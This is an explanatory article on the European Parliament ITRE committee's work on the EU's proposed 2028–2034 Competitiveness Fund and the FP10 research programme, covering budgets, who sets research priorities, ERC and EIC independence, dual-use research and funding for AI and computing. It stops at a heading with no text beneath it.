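# The European Parliament's ITRE committee and the 2028–2034 Competitiveness Fund and research programme

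## The two proposals and who decides on them

The Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) prepares the European Parliament's position on industrial policy, energy and research funding. It leads Parliament's work on two proposed laws that would govern about a fifth of the EU's next long-term budget. One would create a European Competitiveness Fund (ECF), and the other would renew Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Both would run from 2028 to 2034 and fund AI and computing, along with many other things, from cancer research to satellites.

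The EU plans its spending seven years ahead in a multiannual financial framework (MFF), which caps how much annual budgets can spend in each broad area. On 16 July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the framework for 2028–2034 and published its plans for the European Competitiveness Fund (ECF) and Horizon Europe. The Council of the EU's *The EU's long-term budget for 2028–2034* (2026) puts the proposed framework at nearly €2 trillion, and FORWIT, an Austrian advisory council on research, gives the exact sum as €1,985 billion.

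### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on the European Competitiveness Fund (ECF) would give the fund €234.3 billion. The fund could award grants, lend, take shares in companies, guarantee others' loans and make purchases. It could support a technology from applied research through to manufacturing.

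Horizon Europe stays a separate programme, although it is one of the 14 existing EU funding instruments that the ECF is usually said to merge. The Commission's list of 14 also includes the Innovation Fund, which is financed by revenue from the EU's carbon market and does not count towards the €234.3 billion. The other twelve include the Digital Europe programme, the European Defence Fund, the space programme, the health programme EU4Health and InvestEU, a scheme that uses EU guarantees to draw in private investors.

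Most of the fund's money is in four thematic parts, called "policy windows". A further €11 billion is for work that cuts across them, such as advice to companies and help for small firms. Horizon Europe has a matching research budget for each window.

| Policy window | ECF (€ billion, current prices) | Matching research in Horizon Europe (€ billion, current prices) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean transition and industrial decarbonisation | 26.2 | 25.3 |
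| Health, biotech, agriculture and bioeconomy | 20.4 | 19.7 |
| Digital leadership (including AI) | 51.5 | 16.9 |
| Resilience and security, defence industry and space | 125.2 | 6.4 |

More than half of the competitiveness fund is for defence, security and space. In the clean-technology and health windows, the research programme provides nearly as much money as the fund itself, so it matters a good deal there which programme's rules and committees apply.

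The new Horizon Europe will be the EU's tenth framework programme for research, hence its Brussels nickname, FP10. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on FP10 gives it €175 billion, against roughly €93 billion for the current programme, and divides it into four pillars:

- Pillar I, "Excellent Science" (€44.1 billion), contains the European Research Council (ERC), which funds frontier research that scientists propose themselves. It also pays for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships and part of the Commission's in-house research centre.
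- Pillar II, "Competitiveness and Society" (€75.9 billion), funds collaborative research by teams from several countries and organisations. The research budgets in the table above belong here and add up to €68.3 billion. The remaining €7.6 billion is for "Society", which covers subjects such as migration, disinformation and democracy.
- Pillar III, "Innovation" (€38.8 billion), is mostly the European Innovation Council (EIC), which backs start-ups and other attempts to get a technology from the laboratory to the market.
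- Pillar IV, "European Research Area" (€16.3 billion), pays for research facilities and for "widening", the EU's term for helping countries that win few research grants.

Defence research falls outside these pillars. It would have its own specific programme, set up under the ECF regulation, and FP10's rules would not apply to it.

### The €409 billion fund

The ECF and Horizon Europe together total €409 billion, a third figure that is often given as the size of the competitiveness fund alone. The European Commission's newsroom notice *European Competitiveness Fund* gives the two amounts and their sum correctly, but adds to the confusion by describing "the fund" as 21% of the future EU budget, which is true only of the two combined. Kroet (2025) wrote for Euronews that Horizon Europe would now be part of a €410 billion ECF. Formally, there are two regulations with separate budgets, and the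 fund's own budget is €234.3 billion.

All these amounts are in current prices, so they include the inflation the Commission expects up to 2034, at a flat 2% a year. *European competitiveness fund* (Hallak, 2025), a briefing by Parliament's research service, converts them into 2025 prices. The €409.3 billion becomes €362.2 billion, and Horizon Europe's €175 billion becomes €154.9 billion. Comparisons between rival budget demands easily go wrong when one side uses current prices and the other does not.

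### A "tight connection", and the reasons for it

The Commission wants the two programmes to be "tightly connected" and to work as a single pipeline. One rulebook, written into the ECF regulation, would apply to both. The competitiveness part of Pillar II would copy the ECF's four windows. The ECF would provide all EU financing for companies that have outgrown the start-up stage, and the EIC would coordinate with the windows when choosing technological challenges for start-ups.

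The most consequential link concerns work programmes, the documents that fix which topics get money, how much they get and through which calls for proposals. The Commission drafts each work programme, and a committee of national officials votes on the draft. Under the July 2025 plan, the topics for the competitiveness part of Pillar II would go into a dedicated section of the ECF's work programmes and be adopted under the ECF's committee procedure. Universities and many MEPs have fought this provision harder than any other.

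For example, a university and a chip company might develop a new processor with a Pillar II grant. They could then apply to the ECF's digital window for support to manufacture it, under the same rules and, as the European Commission promises on its website, through a single gateway for applicants. Today they would have to find another programme with its own conditions and timetable, which might well have no call open that year.

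The diagnosis behind this comes largely from a September 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. According to this diagnosis, Europe does good research but commercialises little of it. In its FP10 proposal, the European Commission attributes the weakness to obstacles "in the pipeline from innovation to commercialisation". According to Hallak, Draghi also wanted the EU to change its budget by pooling some programmes, simplifying access for applicants and concentrating money on priorities that governments had agreed together.

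The Commission's impact assessment also lists more practical faults. Each EU programme covers one stage of a project and is poorly linked to the programme for the next stage, some programmes overlap, and small firms struggle to apply. A public consultation with 2,034 responses produced similar complaints. The European Court of Auditors has long favoured a simpler set of funds, but it warned in June 2025 that simplification should not reduce accountability.

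The case that something is wrong looks fairly solid, but the case for this particular remedy is weaker. The Commission compared light coordination between the existing programmes, a common rulebook for programmes that stay separate, and consolidation, and chose consolidation. But it relied on one impact assessment, written for the ECF, to support both laws. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of such assessments, found significant shortcomings in it, including on scope and governance. The Commission replies that it dealt with these in the legal texts, but the argument since then has been about governance.

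In the months before July 2025, rumours circulated in Brussels that the Commission would fold the research programme into the ECF altogether. The German MEP Christian Ehler told Science|Business, a news service on research policy, that two weeks before the announcement Horizon "was no longer existing". The Commission kept the programme separate, partly because Article 182 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU calls for a research framework programme in its own right, and partly because, in its view, research takes a long time and needs independence and predictable funding.

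### The rapporteurs

For each law, Parliament appoints a rapporteur, an MEP who drafts its position and leads the negotiations. Ehler, of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), is rapporteur for the FP10 regulation. He has sat in Parliament since 2004 and was rapporteur for both previous research programmes. He is also co-rapporteur for the ECF with Dan Nica, a Romanian from the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), so he negotiates the link between the fund and the research programme in both laws.

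René Repasi, a German S&D member, handles a third text, the "specific programme". It accompanies the FP10 regulation and sets out in more detail how Horizon Europe runs: how the ERC and EIC govern themselves, how the EU chooses its research partnerships with industry, and who adopts the work programmes.

### How much power Parliament has

It depends on the text. For the ECF and the FP10 regulation, Parliament is a full co-legislator. It decides "on an equal footing with the Council", in the words of the European Parliament's *European Competitiveness Fund*, an entry in its database of pending laws. The Council here is the body in which ministers of the 27 member states vote. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

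1. The rapporteur publishes a draft report, and other MEPs table amendments.
2. ITRE votes on the result and on whether to open negotiations, and the full Parliament then has to endorse that mandate.
3. The Council settles its own position.
4. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council meet, with the Commission present, in talks known as trilogues.
5. Both institutions adopt the same text, or there is no law.

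The Council, however, decides alone on the specific programme. It must consult Parliament and wait for its opinion, but may then disregard it. The draft resolution put to ITRE in *Draft report on the proposal for a Council decision* (Repasi, 2026) is accordingly modest. It calls on the Council to notify Parliament if it intends to depart from Parliament's text, and to consult Parliament again if the changes are substantial.

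This is awkward for Parliament, because the provision that moves Pillar II topics into the ECF's work programmes appears in the specific programme. But the specific programme exists only to implement the FP10 regulation, so whatever Parliament secures in the regulation ought to bind the specific programme too. Repasi begins with an amendment that makes this explicit, under which the specific programme could not "modify, supplement or reinterpret" the essentials of the regulation. According to *ITRE Committee presents draft reports on FP10 proposal* (2026), a notice on the Austrian research-policy portal era.gv.at, Ehler's draft would base the committee procedure for Horizon Europe's work programmes exclusively on the FP10 regulation, where the Council cannot change it without Parliament's agreement. The ECF regulation, which contains the other half of the link between FP10 and the ECF, also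 needs Parliament's agreement.

The MFF sets the overall amounts. The Council has to adopt it unanimously, so any one government can block it. Parliament must first consent by an absolute majority of its members, 361 out of 720, so an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against. MEPs can accept or refuse the package, but they cannot amend it. In practice, heads of government do the decisive bargaining over the totals in the European Council.

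ITRE therefore has strong influence over the rules but little over the money. Dal Pont Legrand, Lemoine and colleagues (2026) describe the same division among governments in *The latest developments in European negotiations/programming in the field of R&I*, a note for French research universities. The budget depends on the European Council, while the ministers responsible for competitiveness handle the governance of the two programmes. ITRE can write a larger figure into either regulation, and has done so, but the figure has to fit under the MFF ceiling. The Council negotiates with the amounts left open, in what it calls a partial general approach. Talks on FP10 can start only once governments have a mandate that includes overall funding levels, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026).

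Parliament's only real leverage over funding is its power to refuse consent to the MFF, and ITRE does not hold that power. The vote covers everything from farm subsidies to foreign aid. When Parliament's leaders threatened in 2025 to reject the Commission's budget plan, Ehler told Science|Business that the dispute was mainly about agricultural and structural funds, and that FP10 and the ECF should remain unaffected. He meant this as reassurance, but it also suggests that Parliament would not go as far as rejecting the budget over research.

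The design of the ECF could also cost Parliament some of the control it has now. Under the current framework, Parliament and the Council, as joint budget authority, must approve any shift of money between areas such as research, space and defence. Hallak points out that inside one large fund with broad budget lines, the Commission alone could move money between priorities during the year. Parliament's best chance to prevent this is while the law is still being negotiated. According to era.gv.at's *EP rapporteurs present draft report on the ECF* (2026), Ehler and Nica ask in their draft for clearly separate lines for defence and security, space and critical raw materials within the fourth window. This would make such transfers harder.

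### Calendar

ITRE had expected to vote on FP10 in September or October 2026, and in the event voted on both files in November.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 July 2025 | Commission proposes the MFF, the ECF and FP10 |
| 13 March 2026 | Ehler and Repasi present their draft reports on FP10 |
| April 2026 | Ehler and Nica publish their draft report on the ECF |
| June 2026 | Council agrees its position on FP10, with the budget figures left open |
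| 10 November 2026 | ITRE adopts its positions on the ECF, the FP10 regulation and the specific programme |
| 1 January 2028 | Planned start of both programmes |

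## Who should set the priorities for collaborative research

Four months before the Commission published its plans, Parliament demanded that FP10 be "a stand-alone programme". It did so in an own-initiative report, a resolution that MEPs draw up without waiting for a proposal. ITRE backed the text by 67 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, and the full Parliament adopted it on 11 March 2025 by 472 votes to 75, with 92 abstentions. Times Higher Education's *The European Commission must back down over its research funding plans* described the majority in the full Parliament as resounding.

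The resolution had no legal force, but the Commission made a concession in July 2025 by keeping FP10 separate from the ECF. Science|Business attributed this to months of debate between the two institutions. But the Commission kept control of the programming, as the ECF's work programmes would still contain the topics for the competitiveness part of Pillar II, the largest block of FP10 money. When ITRE members first discussed the plan in January 2026, they agreed that the two programmes had to be separated, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to separate Horizon Europe framework programme from European Competitiveness Fund*.

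### The case for a single work programme

The Commission's argument starts from the gap between research and manufacturing. If officials plan the research on a new battery and the support for producing it in one document, those who write the research topics know what manufacturers are missing, and research teams can see what funding might follow their grants. Separate documents on separate timetables leave this largely to luck. The employers' lobby BusinessEurope agrees, and its chief economist, Lúcio Vinhas de Souza, supports putting Horizon's collaborative research "in an integrated work programme", according to Science|Business' *Draft negotiating position on €409 billion European Competitiveness Fund gets mixed reviews*.

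The European Commission (2026) also denies that basic science would suffer. In its reply to the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, it pointed to the bigger budget for Pillar I and to a clause requiring Pillar II to balance early-stage and late-stage technology. But MEPs object mainly to who picks the topics, which the clause does not specify.

Maive Rute, a deputy director-general in the Commission's industry department, thinks Parliament is "misreading" the link. Science|Business' *Maive Rute says the upcoming competitiveness coordination tool...* reports her remarks from a webinar on 30 March 2026. She said the fund would not be "all just top-down" and that MEPs were pushing for what the Commission already wanted, which was targeted research driven by the challenges industry faces. But she also expected the ECF to bring "further requests on impact, quality and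 delivery on the market", which is roughly what universities fear. She promised more clarity in a later document on coordination, which the Commission had already delayed several times.

### The case for separate programming

Ehler's main argument is economic. *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation* (Ehler, 2026) cites the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion on the danger of "incumbency bias". Established companies want to improve the products they already sell, so the more say they have over research money, the less of it is likely to reach technologies that could replace those products. An industrial fund will find it hard to ignore these companies because they own the factories. Ehler therefore wants research to have its own programming and committees, which would meet regularly with their ECF counterparts.

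His draft allows exceptions to the separation he proposes. Where a sector needs a joint agenda for research and deployment, a dedicated public-private body could spend money from both programmes, provided the exception is justified.

Universities stress that research is hard to predict. Joep Roet of the Netherlands House for Education and Research told Science|Business that researchers should work through Horizon Europe first and the ECF should then scale up whatever looks promising, "rather than doing things the other way around". Seven university and research associations made a similar case in the European University Association's *Investing In What Makes Europe Strong* (2026), calling for the two programmes to be connected but for each to keep its "autonomy and purpose".

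In a speech reported in Science|Business' *Ehler doubles down on call for expert councils in Horizon Europe* (2026), Ehler also said that officials in the Commission's research directorate lacked the knowledge to design good calls. He said they were satisfied if a call opened and the money was spent properly, even when the technology had moved on. He attributed the problem partly to the Commission's decision in 2021 to hand the running of research grants to external agencies. Ehler was arguing for his own proposal, and he gave no estimate of how many calls go wrong this way.

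### Expert councils and Pathway Actions

The proposal for dedicated councils to guide collaborative research came from an expert group led by Manuel Heitor, which evaluated the current Horizon Europe for the Commission in 2024. The Commission left the idea out of its July 2025 plan, and Ehler put it back in his March 2026 draft.

Under that draft, the Commission and national officials would still set the general themes and their budgets in three-year work programmes. Two councils, one for industrial competitiveness and technology and the other for societal challenges, would oversee implementation, with members serving five-year terms. Each theme would have a team of four to six specialists from universities or industry, who would draft the calls and manage the resulting projects (Zilli and Lazarovici, 2026, *EU Commission’s R&I chief pushes back against Parliament proposal for FP10*). The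 specialists would work full time and stay with projects throughout, connecting the projects with one another and with useful outsiders. In a written *Q&A* with Science|Business, Ehler said that "public authorities set the priorities" and experts lead on implementation.

ITRE changed the design in November 2026, adopting a single council of at least 30 independent experts from science, industry and civil society. According to The Brussels Times, the council would advise on priorities, on topics for partnerships with industry and on how to divide the money, and would help draft calls. Helping to draft calls is a weaker power than designing them, but advising on how to divide the money brings the experts closer to the political choices that Ehler had reserved for public authorities. Thirty people can hardly write all the calls for a programme of this size, so much will depend on the staff who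 support them.

The second part of Parliament's answer is the Pathway Action, which Ehler and Nica proposed in their ECF draft. This grant would help bring results into use, but only results from Horizon Europe projects. It could pay for activities such as commercialisation, scaling up, licensing or work on technical standards. The money would come from the ECF, but the independent experts advising Horizon Europe would define the calls. The EIC's existing Transition grants are similar but cover fewer steps, helping some research teams validate a technology and develop a business case.

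### What governments want

Governments agreed their position on 26 June 2026 in the Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026). According to ERA Portal Austria (2026), Ehler welcomed its treatment of the ERC and the EIC but objected that the Council would move the programming of Pillar II into the ECF's governance and had removed references to the freedom of scientific research.

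He is right about the programming. The Council's version of the FP10 regulation places the competitiveness part of Pillar II in "a specific dedicated part" of the ECF's work programmes, and its version of the specific programme contains the same rule. The Council has put one other clause to that effect in square brackets to show that it is leaving that clause until the budget talks, but it has left the rule itself unbracketed in both texts.

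The complaint about research freedom is weaker. A Council working draft from March 2026 included "freedom of scientific research" in a recital's list of values, but the June version dropped the list. The June recital still requires the programme to protect "all values and principles" of the EU's Pact for Research and Innovation, which include freedom of research. Another recital describes academic freedom as central to good research, though in a passage about foreign interference. Ehler had wanted a full recital on the subject, citing the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Recitals, including the one he wanted, explain a law and help courts interpret it but create no obligations of their own.

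The Council has not simply copied the Commission. It wants governments involved before anyone drafts a work programme. In the Council of the European Union's version of the specific programme, the sequence is as follows:

1. The Commission supplies analysis and forecasts to ERAC, a committee that advises on European research policy.
2. ERAC advises on research priorities.
3. The Commission writes a multiannual strategy for Horizon Europe. The part on competitiveness research has to be identical to the corresponding part of the ECF's strategy.
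4. National representatives from the Horizon and ECF committees discuss that part together.
5. The Horizon committee makes recommendations, and only then does the Commission prepare work programmes.

Governments also took up one of the researchers' complaints. They want fewer topics, with shorter descriptions, and a balance between topics set in advance and "bottom-up" research, where applicants propose the question. These changes would make the calls less prescriptive but would not change who writes them.

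### One call under three designs

The table shows how an EU call for research on reliable machine learning would proceed under each design. Such a call might fund work on how to guarantee that software for reading medical scans still works when a hospital buys a new scanner. For Parliament's design, the table uses Ehler's March draft because it spells out the steps.

| | Commission, July 2025 | Council, June 2026 | Ehler's draft, March 2026 |
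|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the topic | Commission officials, with advice from stakeholders | Commission officials, after governments have advised on priorities | The Commission proposes a broad theme, and a small expert team then writes the call |
| Who approves it | National officials, under ECF rules | National officials, under ECF rules | National officials approve the theme and its budget, under FP10 rules |
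| Who pays for the research | FP10 | FP10 | FP10 |
| Who pays for deployment | ECF | ECF | ECF, including through Pathway Actions |

In every version, national officials vote and the ECF pays for deployment. The versions differ most in how much detail the officials vote on. The Commission's work programme might, for example, contain a topic on certifying AI for medical imaging. Researchers with a method for checking any neural network would have to present it as a medical project or wait for another topic. Under Ehler's draft, the officials might approve "trustworthy AI" as a theme, and the expert team could then open a call for the new method without returning to them for approval. The drawback is that no government would have voted on the call itself.

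In ITRE's November version, the single council would help with the drafting. Under any of these designs, scientists with their own research questions could also apply to the European Research Council (ERC), which sets no topics.

### Would the experts do better?

Marc Lemaître, who heads the Commission's research directorate, told ITRE in March 2026 that the councils would add complexity, be expensive to coordinate and undermine the Commission's right to implement programmes. Jan Palmowski of the Guild of European Research-Intensive Universities then said in Science|Business' *Commission pushes back against MEPs’ Horizon Europe proposals* that Lemaître had set the Commission up for "a fight" with Parliament.

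Lemaître has a point about complexity, but it applies to all the proposals. The Commission's alternative, as Zilli and Lazarovici describe it, includes an observatory of emerging technologies, a strategic stakeholders board and "thematic platforms". The Council would add an advisory round with two committees and a joint strategy. Ehler and Nica want another expert panel and a stakeholder group for the ECF. It matters more whether a new body takes work away from an existing one. Ehler's expert teams would do so, because officials would no longer write detailed topics. A council that only comments on drafts would mostly add a step to the process.

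Expert councils might not remove incumbency bias either, because experts can be incumbents too. In a specialised field such as machine-learning verification, four to six leading specialists would probably know many of the applicants and have firm views on which methods to fund. Johannes Jarlebring of the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies expects the rapporteurs' changes to the ECF's advisory bodies to reduce the bias, but only if the Commission picks the right mix of people. Adriana Rodríguez Rivera, an analyst at the consulting firm Climate Strategy and Partners, asked for stronger protection against conflicts of interest and "regulatory capture". Both were talking to Science|Business about the ECF, but the same worries apply to Horizon's experts, who would influence calls more directly.

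Louise Drogoul of the university association Cesaer welcomed Pathway Actions but warned that they must not become "a back door" for changing the purpose or governance of Pillar II. That could happen even if the rules stayed the same, because if researchers know that generous follow-up money exists for certain kinds of results, some will design their Horizon projects to produce them. The same experts would define both sets of calls, so they could correct this or encourage it. The effect would still be weaker than under the Commission's plan, where one work programme would cover both research and deployment from the start.

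There is little evidence on which approach produces better research. The most relevant is the Heitor group's evaluation, which Repasi cites in favour of more self-governance and less prescriptive calls. But this was a panel of experts recommending a larger role for experts, not comparing results. The European Court of Auditors has reviewed both proposals, but its criticisms concern other matters. Agence Europe's *European Competitiveness Fund and Horizon Europe* reports the auditors' complaint that neither the Commission nor governments have full and reliable data on how EU money is used, and that the proposals do not fix this. If that remains true, it will be hard to say in 2034 whether policy-directed or researcher-led calls worked better.

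### The independence of the ERC and the EIC

The Commission proposed to shorten the term of the ERC's president, even though the ERC was supposed to be the safe part of FP10 because its scientists choose what to fund. A shorter term would make the president more dependent on the Commission, which appoints them. Science|Business reported that one Commission official later called the cut "not essential". The Council has settled on a four-year term, renewable once, and would also require the Scientific Council, the body of up to 22 scholars that runs the ERC's scientific strategy, to approve the choice of president.

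A second clause covers the ERC's work programme, which the Scientific Council writes. The Commission may depart from it only if it considers that the law on the specific programme "has not been respected". The exception is narrow, but the Commission decides when it applies. Repasi's draft would keep the exception and require the Commission to explain any departure to the Scientific Council, Parliament and the Council of the EU. It would also make excellence the only criterion for judging proposals under the work programme, so that nobody could add industrial relevance later.

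The EIC is already less independent, because its board only advises. The Commission's text calls for "close coordination and synergy" between the EIC and the ECF's policy windows, which critics could read as encouragement to choose start-ups by industrial priority. Ehler's draft drops the phrase and would give the EIC's programme managers, who oversee groups of projects, an autonomous position within the Commission. Repasi would replace the board's "advice" on the work programme with a "recommendation", which sounds firmer but still would not bind the Commission. The Council keeps close coordination for calls on set challenges and wants most EIC funding to go through open calls.

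### Civil and military research

Horizon Europe, the current programme, funds only research with a civil purpose. The Commission wants FP10 to be open by default to "dual-use" technology, which has both civil and military applications. Science|Business' *The road to FP10 is paved with missing details* reports that Ekaterina Zaharieva, the research commissioner, argues that the EU needs stronger links between civil and military research at a time of geopolitical pressure, and that it would put "appropriate safeguards" in place.

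Repasi objects that dual use undermines the promised budget increase. If projects with military value compete for the same €175 billion, some of the increase will not go to civil science. No one knows how much, because the same project can serve both purposes. For example, a method for checking that an image classifier is reliable would be useful for both scanners and drones.

The Council wants some calls reserved for dual-use technology and would let other calls support it as well. According to the Council's summary of its position, the EIC could also fund advanced technology with a focus on defence, up to a capped share of Pillar III. The Commission had proposed that the EIC use an approach modelled on DARPA, the US military's research agency, for defence and dual-use start-ups. Ehler's draft would keep the method, with programme managers free to take risks, but remove the reference to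 defence.

The Commission had given little detail on the defence research programme planned under the ECF, so Ehler and Nica's draft divides it into three:

- The Vanguard Programme for Early Research in European Defence would back risky early work, with programme managers in charge.
- The Programme for Scaling High-Impact Innovation for European Leadership in Defence would support defence start-ups, partly by buying shares in them through the EIC's investment fund.
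- The Programme for Defence-Oriented Breakthrough Research for Europe would pay for joint applied research on military needs that governments had agreed on, much as the European Defence Fund does now.

The draft set aside €13 billion for defence research and innovation. ITRE's November position on the ECF also includes new support for defence research, according to *MEPs back €30b budget increase to tackle EU’s critical energy and defence needs* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

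Separate programmes would do more to protect civil research budgets than to keep civil results out of military use. All three defence programmes could fund "spin-in" projects, which adapt the results of Horizon Europe research for defence. A university team could therefore develop a checking method with a purely civil grant, and a defence company could later receive ECF money to build that method into a drone.

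## Money and rules for AI and computing

Under the Commission's proposal, the ECF's digital leadership window would receive €51.5 billion over seven years, or about €7.4 billion a year. This amount is "indicative", so actual spending could differ. The window would replace the Digital Europe programme, which now pays for supercomputers, cybersecurity and digital skills, and the digital part of the Connecting Europe Facility, which supports networks such as submarine cables.

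Under the Commission's text, the window could fund AI, supercomputers, quantum technology, chips, robotics, cloud services, 6G networks, cybersecurity and digital identity wallets, among other things. It could also fund training in advanced digital skills and help for companies and public bodies adopting AI. The text also includes AI factories, which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers and help them train models, and gigafactories, which are much larger computing centres for the most demanding models. None of these items has a budget of its own.

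On top of this, FP10 has €16.9 billion for digital research, which AI would share with chips, quantum technology and other digital fields. The Commission has also named next-generation AI as a possible "moonshot", a large project that several EU programmes would support together.

The Commission's plan does not clearly separate AI research from AI deployment, because the digital window's own tasks include research. Ehler and Nica (2026), in *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament*, separate the two more clearly. Under their draft, the window would develop, manufacture and deploy technology, with Pathway Actions to bring in results from Horizon Europe. AI research would then depend mostly on FP10.

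### Four budget lines instead of one

The rapporteurs would also divide the digital money into four lines with fixed amounts.

| Line in the April 2026 draft | € billion, 2028–2034 | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| InvestEU (minimum) | 15 | Guarantees, loans and investment in companies |
| Connectivity and digital public infrastructure | 15 | 5G and 6G, submarine cables, cloud networks, cybersecurity, digital identity wallets |
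| Technology infrastructure | 14 | AI factories and gigafactories, supercomputers, quantum computers, chips, data centres, advanced digital skills |
| Agile digital leadership | 10 | AI, robotics, software, photonics, sensors and new digital technologies |

The four lines add up to €54 billion, or about €7.7 billion a year. That is 5% more than the Commission's window, but the two totals cover different items.

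The difference lies in InvestEU. When the EU guarantees a loan, it sets money aside to cover possible losses, and the company still has to repay the lender. Under the draft, the EU would set aside 50 cents for every euro it guarantees, so €15 billion could back up to €30 billion of guarantees. The Commission's plan has no separate InvestEU amount for digital. It requires at least €17 billion for InvestEU across the whole fund. At most €11 billion of that could come from the budget for cross-cutting work, so the four windows together would have to supply the other €6 billion or more.

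Without InvestEU, the rapporteurs' digital lines come to €39 billion, or €5.6 billion a year. Even if the Commission took the whole €6 billion from its digital window, it would have €45.5 billion left for grants and other spending. The Commission could choose to put more into guarantees, but the rapporteurs push harder for them. Their draft makes InvestEU a favoured way of spending ECF money and would require the Commission to justify every other form of spending. This suits a computing centre that sells its services and can repay a loan better than it suits a public dataset that anyone can download for free.

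Kerstin Jorna, who heads the Commission's industry department, told ITRE on 6 May 2026 that reserving too much of the fund's money in advance would leave it unable to respond to new risks, according to Science|Business' *Parliament committees fight to preserve sectoral funding in Competitiveness Fund*. Ehler sympathised but said that governments would never accept full flexibility. His draft would let the Commission shift up to 5% of a budget line on its own, which for the technology infrastructure line is €700 million. The Commission would need the backing of national officials to shift more.

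In its *ECF Assessment* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, welcomed the clearer amounts. Some of those companies could receive the money, and the association's figures should be read with care. For example, it counts €14.73 billion for "the digitalisation of energy infrastructures", but that line would also pay for electricity grids, hydrogen and carbon storage. Earlier in the year, in *Amendments to the Competitiveness Fund and Horizon Europe* (2026), it asked for AI, connectivity and chips to receive money from all four windows, and for at least 25% of the whole EU budget to go to critical technologies. On the Commission's figures, 25% would be about €496 billion, more than the ECF and Horizon Europe combined.

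ITRE's November position increased the fund's total size. The Brussels Times reports changes for energy, defence, housing and raw materials but gives no new digital amounts, so the four lines are best read as the rapporteurs' proposal, not ITRE's final position.

### Paying for gigafactories

AI factories, gigafactories and supercomputers fall under the €14 billion line for technology infrastructure, which could pay for both building and running them. That line, which averages €2 billion a year, would also have to cover chips, quantum computing, data centres and skills.

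Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). That is roughly €4.3 billion each, and the total is more than twice the whole budget line. But much of the €30 billion would come from outside the EU budget. If the line paid a fifth, for example, that would take €6 billion and leave €8 billion for everything else it funds, or a little over €1.1 billion a year.

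The draft would let joint undertakings, partnerships that the EU sets up with industry or governments, run some of this infrastructure. The other partners would then have to contribute at least as much as the EU. The Commission wanted them to contribute money, while Ehler and Nica would also accept contributions in kind, such as staff or equipment. That should make partners easier to find, but it would also make their contributions harder to measure.

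Some EU money could come before 2028. ITRE has asked for the current Digital Europe programme to help build and run AI factories and gigafactories for defence-related AI, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs back measures to boost EU support for security and defence investments*. A summary in the Parliament's database of laws also mentions AI factories and gigafactories among the digital projects for the Connecting Europe Facility.

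### The agile procedure

For the €10 billion "agile digital leadership" line, Ehler and Nica propose a different way of spending the money:

1. The Commission adopts a work programme that sets only the budget, the objectives and the areas to support.
2. It appoints teams of five programme managers after an open call. They need a background in science or technology and serve for 42 months, renewable once.
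3. The managers work out a strategy with companies, researchers and others in the field. They then design the calls and write the criteria for choosing projects.
4. They regularly check how much private money each call has attracted, whether it is meeting its objectives, what results it has produced and how many errors or irregularities have occurred.
5. If a call or activity is off track, they can continue it, redirect it or end it. Any money they free up goes to other digital activities in the fund.

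Suppose a work programme includes AI for manufacturing. The managers could open a call for software that spots faulty parts, see after a year that the projects were making no progress, and move the remaining money to robots that repair the parts. Under the usual procedure, such a change might have to wait for a new work programme.

The rapporteurs, Ehler and Nica, say that preparing a work programme often takes more than a year, including the drafting inside the Commission. A call on AI can therefore easily be out of date by the time it opens.

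The agile section would be subject to less outside control. In the Commission's plan, national officials would give a non-binding opinion on digital work programmes. Ehler and Nica would drop that opinion and have the Commission adopt the ECF's work programmes as delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can veto. This would give Parliament more power over most of the fund, but in the agile section the veto would apply to a document with very little in it, and neither institution could veto the calls.

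This would also be the only part of the fund where the EU could give a project money without a call for proposals, in exceptional cases and with a written justification. Direct awards can make sense when only one company can do the job, but they are also the easiest way to favour a company. The draft leaves it to the Commission to prevent conflicts of interest among the managers.

The choice of indicators is also a weakness. Managers who have to show that EU money attracted private money will be tempted to fund projects that investors already like, which need public support least.

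Marc Botenga of the Left group complained in the May debate that "excessive flexibility" would concentrate power in the Commission and make it harder for smaller organisations to plan and get funding. Benedetta Scuderi said that the Greens would table amendments for a clearer structure and more democratic control. Rihards Kols of the European Conservatives and Reformists wanted a binding role for Parliament and governments, especially in defence. Science|Business reports these as comments on the whole fund, but they also apply to the agile section, where a small company that has spent months on an application has more to lose than a large one if the call changes or closes.

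The procedure would cover less than a fifth of the rapporteurs' digital budget, which seems a reasonable size for an experiment. However, the April text appears to contain a numbering mistake. According to the introduction, agile digital leadership would have short work programmes, but the article that should provide for them refers to the section on technology infrastructure. Read literally, the article would allow short work programmes for gigafactories but not for the programme managers' calls.

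### European suppliers

The Commission wants the digital window to help create a home market for technology "made in Europe". The window's calls could favour European applicants, require recipients to buy a minimum share of their equipment from eligible suppliers, or stop them from transferring results to ineligible countries for up to five years after a project ends.

Ehler and Nica would allow such conditions only to protect security, economic security or the capacity to manufacture critical technologies. They would also extend the preference to companies in countries associated with the relevant part of the fund. Jarlebring, the Swedish policy researcher, told Science|Business that the aim was "to keep Europe open to business".

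This narrowing would probably change little for AI. Under the draft, a call counts as essential to economic security if it concerns a technology on the Commission's 2023 list of critical technologies, which includes AI, advanced chips and quantum technology.

A new price rule could matter more. Both versions exempt recipients from buying European when they cannot reasonably get what they need from eligible suppliers. The rapporteurs add that a price difference above 25% may count as unreasonable. If a gigafactory could buy American AI chips for €1 billion and the nearest European equivalent cost €1.3 billion, it could probably buy the American ones. The preference may therefore help European software and cloud companies more than European makers of AI chips. The price rule fits Ehler's warning in the May debate that, without a clear definition of competitiveness, the fund might "permanently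 subsidise the cost gap between European industry and global competitors".

Companies from countries outside the fund could still join projects at their own expense. They would receive EU money only if this was essential for the EU's resilience or security, or for reducing its dependence on a few suppliers.

### Which countries benefit

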